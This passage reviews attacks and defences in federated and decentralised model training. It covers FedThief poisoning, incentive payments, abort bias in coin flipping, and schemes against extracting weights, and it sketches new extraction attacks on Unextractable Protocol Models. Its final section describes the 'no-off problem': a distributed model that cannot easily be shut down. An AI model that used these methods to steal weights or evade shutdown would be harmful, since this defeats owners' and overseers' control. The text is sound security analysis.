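The stronger kind, a *triangulation attack*, works from any starting position. A sends a point slightly off the current line and watches how far the line moves. If it barely moves, the others have a lot of data. Similarly, if an average is 15 and adding a 16 moves it to 15.2, there must have been four points before. A regression with $d$ features has $d+1$ coefficients, so A sends $d+1$ test points, then one more to spoil the line if needed. With ten features, that makes up to 12 updates. Gafni and Tennenholtz prove that no triangulation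 attack works with $d-2$ updates or fewer, but another kind of attack might.

In the periodic protocol, A sees only the combined effect of its own report and everyone else's. The proof shows that for any lie that changes the result, the others could have sent data that prevents A from working out the true result. A therefore can't always recover the true result, but it might still do so most of the time, or get close enough. Gafni and Tennenholtz leave open what happens if A accepts a small error. Rounds also don't protect the others if A knows its share of the average, as in the example with two estimates.

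The theorems don't apply directly to neural networks, where the order of the updates affects the final model. Under FedAsync, A could exactly correct the first version after its upload by subtracting its distortion times the mixing weight. But the others then train from the distorted version. If their training halves every error, a distortion of 3 soon shrinks to 1.5, and subtracting 3 would overcorrect. A would need to know how quickly its distortion fades for each of the model's weights.

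### FedThief

Zhang and Ye (2025), in *FedThief*, avoid this problem by having the attacker maintain several models instead of trying to repair the shared one:

| Model | How the attacker trains it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Private | On the attackers' own data, without the server's updates | Keeping a model that the attack doesn't damage |
| Malicious | By following the server's updates | Producing updates that don't stray too far from the global model |
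| Error | With the distorted updates that the attacker sends | Showing what the distortion does to a model |
| Ensemble | By combining the predictions of the other three | The attacker's final product |

In each round, the attacker calculates an honest update $g_m$ for the malicious model and uploads a distorted version:

$$\tilde g_m = g_m + \beta\,\delta$$

An existing poisoning attack supplies both the direction of the distortion, $\delta$, and its size, $\beta$, so FedThief does the same damage to the global model as that attack would alone.

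Each attacker sets aside a fifth of its data to fit the ensemble. For each of these examples, the three models produce a score for every class, and a logistic regression learns to predict the correct class from the scores. The regression can learn to treat a high score from the error model as evidence against a class. The attackers average their fitted regressions, then train the private model to predict the correct labels and to imitate the ensemble.

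Zhang and Ye tested this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 50 participants, of whom 20% or 40% were attackers. All participants had similar data, and training took 40 rounds. They paired three poisoning attacks with six aggregation rules. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under LIE ("A Little Is Enough"), an attack that makes small changes to get past filters. Bulyan is an aggregation rule that combines Krum's selection with a median or trimmed mean.

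| Aggregation rule | Global model, no attack | Global model, 20% attackers | Attackers' ensemble, 20% | Global model, 40% attackers | Attackers' ensemble, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 61.3% | 50.8% | 53.1% | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| Median | 55.3% | 49.4% | 50.9% | 31.6% | 51.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 56.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| MultiKrum | 56.2% | 49.6% | 52.5% | 30.1% | 51.8% |
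| Bulyan | 59.4% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 16.2% | 51.6% |

Robust aggregation didn't protect the honest participants here. With 40% attackers, all four robust rules did worse than FedAvg. One possible reason is that LIE's updates look typical, so a rule that discards unusual updates may keep them and throw out honest ones.

The attackers' lead depends heavily on their share of the participants. With 20% attackers, it was never more than 4.3 points on any dataset, and in 9 of 54 settings their ensemble was slightly worse than the global model. With 40%, the ensemble was always better, by 1.3 to 35.4 points on CIFAR-10.

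On CIFAR-10, the attackers' ensemble was always 2.6 to 9.3 points less accurate than the global model would have been without an attack. The participants in Shoham and Tennenholtz's theory, who care about their own result first, would therefore not use FedThief. It makes sense only for someone willing to accept a worse model to get further ahead of rivals.

Much of the lead comes from the attackers' own data. They pool the updates to their private models, so with 20 attackers, those models learn from 40% of all the data. The private model alone reached 50.2% accuracy under another attack, Min-Sum, with FedAvg on CIFAR-10, compared with 38.8% for the global model. Adding the other two models in an ensemble raised this to 56.0%. With ten attackers, the private model reached 49.3%, below the damaged global model's 54.9%, and the ensemble reached 57.6%. Zhang and Ye didn't test a lone attacker,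 which in their setup would have only 2% of the data.

The tests all used synchronous rounds, so it is unknown how well FedThief would work with asynchronous updates. The attacker's side should be easy to adapt, since A could replace its malicious model with each version it downloads.

Honest participants may notice that something is wrong. When 40% of participants were attackers, Zhang and Ye found that honest participants often did worse than they would have by training alone. B could discover this by testing the global model on some of its own data, and then go back to its own model. *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* (2019) suggests that all participants run such a test and stop training if a majority report poor results. This limits the damage, but A still keeps its ensemble.

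### Paying participants to be honest

Another option is to make lying unprofitable. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, start with $N$ participants who want to estimate an unknown mean $\mu$. Participant $i$ ends up with an estimate $\theta^i$ and gets the reward

$$R^i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert\theta^j-\mu\rVert^2 - \lambda_i\lVert\theta^i-\mu\rVert^2$$

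The first term is the other participants' average error, and the second is the participant's own error, weighted by $\lambda_i$, which is how much it cares about accuracy. This describes FedThief's attackers better than a strict preference for accuracy does, because a participant with a low $\lambda_i$ will accept a worse estimate if its rivals' estimates get much worse.

Without payments, A gains by lying more as long as B gives the shared average any weight, even if B protects itself by relying more on its own data. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no *Nash equilibrium* in which all the lies are of finite size. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy.

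Their solution is to charge participants for being far from the average. If $m^i$ is the estimate that participant $i$ sends and $\bar m$ is the average of all the estimates sent, the participant pays

$$p^i = c\,\lVert m^i-\bar m\rVert^2 - \frac{c}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert m^j-\bar m\rVert^2$$

The second part shares out everyone else's charges, so the payments add up to zero and the server makes neither a profit nor a loss. For example, suppose the true value is 12 and $c=1$. A's honest estimate is 12, but A can add 6 to it. (Negative payments are money received.)

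| Participant | Honest estimate | Payment if A is honest | Estimate sent if A lies | Payment if A lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | −1 | 18 | 11 |
| B | 11 | 0.5 | 11 | 0.5 |
| C | 13 | 0.5 | 13 | −11.5 |

The lie moves the average from 12 to 14, so B's and C's squared error rises from 0 to 4. That is worth 4 to A, but its payment increases by 12. For other values of $c$, the increase is $12c$, so lying doesn't pay if $c$ is above one third. Dorner and colleagues' general condition is

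$$c > \frac{1}{(N-1)^2-1}$$

which is also one third for three participants, and 1/80 for ten. The compensation is less reliable. In the example, C gets all of it and B gets nothing extra, even though the lie harms both equally.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Participants value money and accuracy on the same scale.
- Their data come from a common source, and nobody knows in advance that its own data are unusual.
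- A liar can't use outside knowledge of the true value.
- Nobody colludes. A large enough group could shift the average towards its own lies and pay less.

The scheme also requires at least three participants. Two participants are always equally far from their average, so their payments cancel out. The scheme therefore can't fix the two-estimate example at the start of this section.

If participants can't exchange money, the server can add noise to the average it sends to anyone whose estimate looks suspicious. The first versions of the paper claimed that this also made honesty an equilibrium. Dorner and colleagues later found a gap while using a language model to help formalise the results in Lean, a proof-checking language. A participant that ignores the server's average isn't harmed by the noise, so it can lie without limit. The corrected theorem holds only if every participant gives the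 average some weight. A bank that already has a good model and joins only to spoil its rivals' models would not meet this condition.

For models trained over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues prove that large enough payments can make the most profitable lie as small as the server likes. The proof covers only a simple type of loss function and random noise whose size the liar chooses in advance, so it doesn't apply to distortions in a chosen direction, like some of those FedThief can use. In experiments with neural networks on handwritten characters and tweets, three random participants contributed at each step, and near-zero noise was the most profitable choice when the payments were large enough. On the handwriting task, 90% of honest participants paid less than 0.006 in total, compared with the 0.042 that one of the larger lies added to everyone's loss on the same scale.

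Participants may also lie without wanting to harm anyone, because their data differ. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four participants whose ideal values for a weight are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5. Honest training settles at 1.25. If the first participant triples its updates, training settles at 0.94, which is better for that participant and worse for the one that wants 2. The paper's payment rule makes honesty nearly optimal in such cases, and it removed the incentive to exaggerate in tests on three tasks.

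Both schemes were designed for rounds, and asynchronous updates could make the payments unfair. In the previous section's example, a fresh honest update was +0.5 and a stale one was +5. If A and B send +0.5 and C sends +5, C must pay 6.75 under Dorner and colleagues' formula with $c=1$, even though all three are honest. FedAsync also has no batch of updates to average.

### Stopping before the others get the result

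A participant that receives the result before the others can keep it from them without lying. Suppose A and B want to flip a coin by exchanging messages. A seals a random bit in an envelope, B announces a random bit, and A opens the envelope. The result is heads if the bits match. A knows the result as soon as B announces its bit, so if A wants heads and sees tails, it can refuse to open the envelope. If B then flips a coin of its own, B ends up with heads 75% of the time.

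More rounds of messages make this advantage smaller but can't remove it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considers any two-party protocol with $r$ rounds in which honest parties agree on the result with probability at least $\frac{1}{2}+\varepsilon$. One of the parties can always shift the probability of heads for the other by at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4r+1}$$

If honest parties always agree, then $\varepsilon=\frac{1}{2}$, and with ten rounds the shift is at least 1.2 percentage points.

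The proof compares what each party would output if the other quit at a given point. These two fallback results are independent before the first message and must agree by the end, so at some point one party's fallback must reveal something about the result that the other's doesn't yet reflect. A cheat follows the protocol up to that point and uses its own fallback to decide when to quit. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the cheat calculates only what an honest party could.

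The limit also applies to larger groups if at least half of the members may be dishonest, since the group can then be treated as two parties. Beimel, Omri and Orlov (*Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*) describe the unavoidable bias as proportional to $1/r$. But if fewer than half the members are dishonest and everyone can broadcast to everyone else, Beaver (*Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors*) shows that a group can calculate any function of its private inputs. In principle, A, B and C can therefore tolerate one cheat, but two hospitals training alone can't.

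A coin flip is a simple joint calculation, so a method that guaranteed fair delivery of every joint result would also have to guarantee fair coin flips. Cleve's theorem therefore rules out such a method without an honest majority. We can infer little from the theorem about how much A would gain by quitting a particular training run. If participants exchange usable models throughout training, quitting one round early deprives B of one round of improvement, which is very small near the end. A has much more to gain if the participants train an encrypted model and unlock it only at the end, because who gets the model then depends on the last message.

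With a trusted server, no participant can withhold the others' copies of the model. But the participants then depend on the server, which could keep the final model or send it only to A. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has the server prove that it combined the updates correctly. This proof can expose a false result, but it can't force the server to send a result at all.

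Secure aggregation has a similar gap. The extended protocol in *Flamingo* (2023) lets the server detect an incorrect result, but it doesn't guarantee a correct one or identify the participant who spoiled the calculation. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) replaces the single server with several, some of which may be malicious. It allows for unpredictable message delays, but training still runs in rounds.

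There seems to be no published demonstration in federated learning of anyone withholding the finished model. In the closest experiment, *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning*, Han, Patel and colleagues (2023) had participants quit and keep the global model as soon as it was good enough on their own data. On CIFAR-10, the model's average accuracy across all participants' data fell from a peak of about 46% before anyone left to about 22%.

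These participants quit to save effort, but a competitor could do so to harm the others. The damage was so large because the participants had very different data, so the rest couldn't replace what each departure took away. Han and colleagues' remedy, ADA-GD, adjusts each update so that participants who are close to satisfied don't reach their target before the others. They prove that it can prevent departures while still reaching a good model for everyone, if such a model exists and the loss functions are simple enough.

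ADA-GD needs every remaining participant's loss and gradient for the same version of the model, which an asynchronous server doesn't have. An asynchronous server would also take longer to detect a departure, because a participant that has left for good at first looks like a slow one.

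## Can a model be trained jointly without any participant holding a full copy?

Yes, but participants then depend on whoever holds the model, or on each other, every time they want to use it. Watermarks and tracing only help once a dishonest participant has a copy, while the designs in this section try to keep participants from getting one. The server can send each participant only a fraction of the model, participants can train on encrypted values, or they can divide the network's layers among themselves.

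### Sending each participant a slice

In *FedSlice* (2023), the server enlarges the model before training starts by replacing each layer with ten parallel *branches*, which have the same structure but different weights, and adding a small fusion layer to combine their outputs. Each participant gets one randomly chosen branch from every layer. Together these form a working network about a tenth the size of the server's model, which the participant trains on its own data. The server averages each branch's weights across the participants that trained it, then trains the enlarged model on public data so that the branches work well together.

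The table shows accuracy when the server uses FedAvg. For EMNIST and CIFAR-10, the participants had similar data.

| Dataset | Ordinary federated learning | *FedSlice*, server's model | *FedSlice*, participants' slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwriting) | 79.8% | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 50.5% | 12.9% |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 73.8% | 75.0% | 3.7% |
| Shakespeare (text) | 41.3% | 39.5% | 27.9% |
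| CelebA (faces) | 88.9% | 86.0% | 53.7% |

Across three aggregation methods, a slice was on average 43% as accurate as the server's model, but this varied widely by dataset. The FEMNIST slices were useless, while the EMNIST slices kept 85% of the server model's accuracy, and a thief could train them further.

Training took about 14% longer on CIFAR-10. The server also needs public data similar to the participants' data (the experiments set aside 5% of each dataset).

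Participants can also pool their slices. For a model with three layers and ten branches, *FedSlice* estimates that collecting every branch would take about 39 colluders on average. A single attacker could instead register about 39 times. The attacker would still lack the fusion layers, but these only average and normalise the branches' outputs, so they have few weights and are probably easy to retrain.

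The design suits large groups better than small ones. If only A, B and C took part, at least seven of the ten branches in each layer would never learn from any participant's data. *FedSlice* protects the server from B and C, but it doesn't protect them from the server, because the server keeps the whole model.

### Training on encrypted values

In *Pencil* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), one *model owner* trains a network with the help of several *data owners*. The data owners see only the model's predictions on their own training data, never the weights.

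Suppose the model has a weight of 3 and the data owner has an input of 7. The data owner sends the 7 under *homomorphic encryption*, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The model owner multiplies the encrypted 7 by 3, subtracts a random 15, and sends back the result, which the data owner decrypts to 6. The product is 21, but the data owner knows only the 6 and the model owner knows only the 15. (The actual method uses remainders after division by a very large number, so the 6 reveals nothing about the 21.) For a layer with weights $W$, bias $b$ and input $X$, the two sides end up with

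$$Y_{\text{data owner}} = WX - s, \qquad Y_{\text{model owner}} = s + b$$

where $s$ is random. The two shares add up to the layer's output, and both sides carry them into the next layer. After each training step, the model owner receives the update to the weights, to which the data owner can add noise to protect its data.

The encryption barely affects accuracy. A small CIFAR-10 model reached 71.7%, compared with 72.3% for ordinary training. But ten passes over the data took 229 hours on a fast local network, even after Liu and colleagues moved much of the encryption work to a preparation phase. The two sides exchanged about 17 terabytes, or 35 megabytes per image on each pass. Liu and colleagues trained a version of the much larger ResNet-50 in under eight hours, but only by starting from a public model and training a new classifier on top of it.

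The security proof assumes that everyone follows the protocol, although they may collude to spy on each other. It therefore doesn't cover a data owner that sends harmful updates.

The model owner still has a full copy, so if A is the owner, it can sell the model without B and C ever having held it. Other cryptographic methods split the weights into random shares held by several servers, so that nobody has the full model. According to Liu and colleagues, two colluding servers can break most of these methods. The participants can avoid this by acting as the servers themselves and using a scheme that needs everyone's share to recover the weights, but each additional participant then makes training much slower.

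### Dividing up the layers

A network can also be cut into *stages* of several consecutive layers each. *Go With The Flow* (2025) describes *pipeline parallelism*, in which different devices run different stages and pass signals to one another, so that together they behave as one model. If the devices belong to different participants, each participant sees only the weights of its own stage and the signals that pass through it.

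Participants in this kind of training mainly contribute computing power, and the training data can be public. This isn't federated learning, in which each participant trains the whole model on private data. *A Third Path* (Long, 2025) draws the same distinction. A hospital that joined with private scans would take some risk, because other participants would process signals derived from them.

Participants can train the stages asynchronously. *Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization* (2025) tested a method for this with SWARM, a system for pipeline training over the internet. The method was more stable than SWARM's own asynchronous mode and learned faster than its synchronous one.

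However, a patient attacker can collect every stage, one at a time, by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) calls this a *piecewise Sybil attack*. The paper's method, first presented at NeurIPS in 2025, is meant to prevent stages collected at different times from fitting together.

All eight researchers work at Pluralis Research, which Alexander Long founded. The company has raised $7.6 million and plans to reward contributors with part-ownership of the models they train. The plan only works if nobody can take the model, so Pluralis has a strong commercial interest in the method's success.

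| Design | What a participant sees | Who has the whole model | Reported cost | What participants must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FedSlice* | One branch of each layer | The server | About 14% more training time | The server |
| Pencil (Liu and colleagues) | Predictions on its own data | The model owner | 229 hours for a small CIFAR-10 network | The model owner, and everyone to follow the protocol |
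| Unextractable Protocol Models (Long and colleagues) | Its own stage and the signals passing through it | Nobody, if the method works | 1.6% more training time | The protocol's rules and an honest majority |

### Making the stages incompatible

Let $V$ be the last weight matrix in one stage and $U$ the first in the next. The method inserts a random matrix $M$ and its inverse between them, which changes nothing because the two cancel out:

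$$XVU = XV(MM^{-1})U = X(VM)(M^{-1}U)$$

The first stage then replaces $V$ with $VM$, the second replaces $U$ with $M^{-1}U$, and both are supposed to delete $M$. They repeat this regularly with a new random matrix, for example every 30 seconds.

Here is an example with two-by-two matrices:

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\quad U=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

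$$VM=\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\-1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad M^{-1}U=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $(1,1)$, the four combinations of old and new weights give:

| First stage | Second stage | Signal between them | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | (4, 3) | (11, 3) |
| New | New | (−3, 4) | (11, 3) |
| Old | New | (4, 3) | (2, −4) |
| New | Old | (−3, 4) | (−2, 4) |

An attacker that held the new second stage would have seen $M$ when it was added, so the attacker could still repair a mismatch of one step. If the two copies are more than one step apart, the attacker lacks at least one of the matrices needed for the repair. The protocol therefore makes newcomers wait two steps before they get a stage.

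The method doesn't work with every training algorithm. Adam, a very common one, keeps a running average of squared gradients. Squaring removes the signs, so participants can't convert these averages when the matrices change. Long and colleagues used Muon instead. Asynchronous training could cause another problem, because a late gradient might arrive in the form that matched the old matrices. The receiver would have to keep $M$ long enough to convert it. Long and colleagues didn't test the method with asynchronous training.

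### The odds of collecting a full set

Let $p$ be the attacker's share of all the machines, $R$ the number of copies of each stage, $S$ the number of stages and $T$ the number of time steps, with one change of matrices per step. If the protocol assigns machines at random in every step, the attacker's chance of collecting every stage *without* the method is

$$\left[1-(1-p)^{RT}\right]^S \approx (pRT)^S$$

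With the method, Long and colleagues argue that the attacker must get all the stages within three consecutive steps, because it can then convert them all to the middle one. This gives

$$1-\Big(1-\big[1-(1-p)^{3R}\big]^S\Big)^{T-2} \approx (T-2)(3pR)^S$$

Both approximations hold only when the values involved are small.

In a run with ten stages, five copies of each stage and a step every 30 seconds, an attacker with 1% of the machines has a 98% chance of collecting all ten stages within an hour (120 steps) if the method isn't used. With the method, the chance of getting a given stage within three steps is $1-0.99^{15}\approx 0.14$, and the chance of getting all ten is about three in a billion. A year has roughly a million three-step windows, so the attacker's chance over a year is about 0.3%.

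The result is very sensitive to the inputs, as these values from the exact formulas show:

| Attacker's share | Copies of each stage | Stages | Without the method, one hour | With the method, one day | With the method, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 10 | 98% | 0.0008% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 20 | 10 | Over 99% | 65% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 20 | 20 | Over 99% | 0.04% | 13% |
| 5% | 5 | 10 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

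Long and colleagues say that $3pR$ should be below about 0.2. It is 0.15 in the first row, 0.6 in the next two and 0.75 in the last.

The formulas overstate the danger in one respect, since a real protocol would keep most machines on the same stage. The joining delay also prevents one machine from holding two stages within three steps, so an attacker with fewer machines than stages can't collect a matching set this way. But ten machines isn't many, and if the protocol restricted each participant to one stage, an attacker could register as ten participants.

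Stages also have to be assigned at random, and newcomers mustn't be able to choose theirs. Long and colleagues assume that the protocol ensures this, but they don't explain who assigns the stages or how participants could check the assignments.

### Comparing two copies of one stage

There seems to be a gap in the argument that the attacker needs every stage at nearly the same time. An attacker that holds the *same* stage twice can calculate the missing matrix from the weights. In the example, it would have $V$ from the first visit and $VM$ from the second, and

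$$V^{-1}(VM) = M$$

This also works if the matrices changed many times between the visits, in which case the result is their product. Some weights in a transformer stage depend only on the matrices at its entrance and others only on those at its exit, so the attacker can find both products.

Suppose the attacker holds stages 1 and 2 together on Monday, and stages 2 and 3 together on Friday. It can compare its two copies of stage 2 to work out how to convert Monday's pair to match Friday's. The attacker therefore needs to hold both stages of each neighbouring pair at about the same time, but it can collect different pairs months apart.

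Long and colleagues give a formula for this easier task, although they apply it only to networks without the skip connections that transformers have:

$$\Big[1-\big(1-\big[1-(1-p)^{3R}\big]^2\big)^{T-2}\Big]^{S-1}$$

The attacker in the first row of the table has a 40% chance of succeeding within an hour and an almost 100% chance within a day.

Long and colleagues don't analyse this attack, and it needs testing on a real model. It should work best once training has finished, because the random matrices are then the only thing changing the weights. During training, learning also changes the weights, so the comparison is only approximate. If the attack works, security depends mostly on preventing anyone from holding two neighbouring stages. Long and colleagues suggest some measures for this, such as keeping machines in the same stage and giving priority to those that have waited longest.

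### What the method costs and what it protects

With 32-bit numbers, the random matrices don't noticeably harm the model. Long and colleagues changed the matrices 10,000 times in two small language models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. *Perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.01. With 16-bit numbers, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable, unless each participant kept a high-precision copy of its weights on disk.

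For a finished model with new matrices every 30 seconds, they report 3% more delay, 0.1% more data traffic and 10% more graphics memory. With new matrices every 100 steps, training took 1.6% more time and less than 1% more memory. They trained GPT-2 models of three sizes, and the final loss was always within 0.01 of the loss from ordinary training.

These results are for *orthogonal* matrices, which rotate or reflect signals without stretching them. Matrices that stretched signals strongly made a stolen set somewhat harder to repair, but they also ruined training.

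The researchers then tested an attacker who has every stage of Llama 3.2 1B, but from different points in training. The assembled model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Further training repaired it, but reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the tokens (pieces of text) needed to train from scratch, and reaching 17 took about 80%.

This is good evidence against simple retraining, at least for a model of this size. However, the test used a mismatch between every pair of neighbouring layers, and an attacker that obtained several layers together would have fewer mismatches to repair. It could also freeze the stolen weights and train only the missing matrices. Each boundary has a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, or 4.2 million numbers, while the whole model has over a billion weights. Long and colleagues don't report results for this approach.

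The 60% figure also falls short of the company's earlier goal. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) defined an unextractable model as one that costs more to extract than to train from scratch. The later paper argues that even 10% of the training cost would probably be too much for an attacker, which is plausible for a very large model but not for a small one.

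All the experiments ran on a single machine, so they didn't include real network delays or an attacker who watches the timing of messages. Long and colleagues cite a public run in which participants trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model in stages over the internet. The run shows that people can train a fairly large model this way, but not that the model would be safe from theft.

### Copying the model through its inputs and outputs

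The signals between stages can also reveal the missing matrices. If the same input passes through the model at two different times, the signals $X$ and $X'$ at a boundary differ only by the product $B$ of the matrices added in between:

$$X' = XB$$

With enough varied signals, the attacker can solve this for $B$. Long and colleagues acknowledge that extraction would then take very little effort, but they consider it impractical because an input is unlikely to appear twice. They also suggest checking for participants that insert fake signals.

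However, a customer of the finished model can submit the same text as often as they like. For Llama 3.2 1B, a text of at least 2,048 tokens might be enough. The attacker would still need the text to pass through their own machines both times, and would have to recognise it there. Random routing makes this harder but not impossible.

An attacker could also ignore the weights and train a new model to imitate the finished model's answers. Long and colleagues mention earlier attacks of this kind, including one that copied translation systems, but their method isn't designed to stop them. Anyone who can buy access can try this, so the protocol would have to limit or monitor queries. A cheaper imitation that is nearly as good could still take most of the original's customers.

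### Depending on the protocol for access

In ordinary federated learning, a participant that loses access still has the last version of the model it downloaded. With an unextractable model, a participant has only one stage of the model, which is useless by itself, so it can't take the model elsewhere if the protocol raises its prices, changes its rules or loses too many participants.

Long (2024) argues that this dependence makes such a project affordable. Contributors would receive credentials in proportion to the computing they provide, and could use them to query the model or sell them to others. If anyone could extract the model, they could run it more cheaply in a data centre, and the credentials would be worth little.

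Long doubts that volunteers alone could compete with large companies. The volunteer project Folding@home peaked at about 1.2 exaFLOPS of computing power in 2020, while the chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would provide about 350 exaFLOPS. Payment can attract much more hardware. Long estimates that Bitcoin mining used 17 gigawatts of electricity in 2022, around 70 times as much as Meta's chips would need. However, most Bitcoin machines use specialised chips that can't train a neural network.

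The payments also require a way to check that participants did the work. Long wrote in 2024 that no effective proofs of this existed for the largest models. Participants could instead put down a deposit and lose it if a spot check finds false work. The security analysis of Unextractable Protocol Models assumes that the protocol can verify everyone's work.

Keeping the model available also conflicts with keeping it secret. Suppose half the machines leave at random because the model no longer earns much. With ten stages and five copies of each, there is a 27% chance that every copy of some stage disappears, which makes the rest of the model useless until someone retrains that stage. With 20 copies, the chance is about one in 100,000. But going from five copies to 20 raises a small attacker's chance of extracting the model within a day from almost zero to 65%, according to the earlier table.

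### The "no-off problem"

The copies that keep a model available also make it hard to shut down. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but a model spread over many participants keeps running as long as enough of them stay online to cover every stage. Long calls this the "no-off problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of the approach. Participants who earn money from a dangerous model have a reason to keep running it, and if some leave, the income may attract others to replace them.

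Long suggests that if the protocol relies on spot checks and deposits, outsiders could stop a dangerous training run by repeatedly joining and sending bad updates, though they would lose their deposits. Better verification would rule this out and might leave only physical measures, such as cutting communication lines. Sabotage also wouldn't help against a finished model.

Long nevertheless argues that the approach would make advanced AI safer overall, because the training data and methods would be public, control would be shared among many participants, and nobody could take the weights and remove the model's safeguards. No experiment has tested these arguments about governance. Long and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper that outsiders couldn't inspect or disable the weights, which makes safety evaluations harder. They suggest that a diverse group of participants should monitor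 the model's behaviour and enforce rules for its use, although those participants might lose income if they shut the model down.
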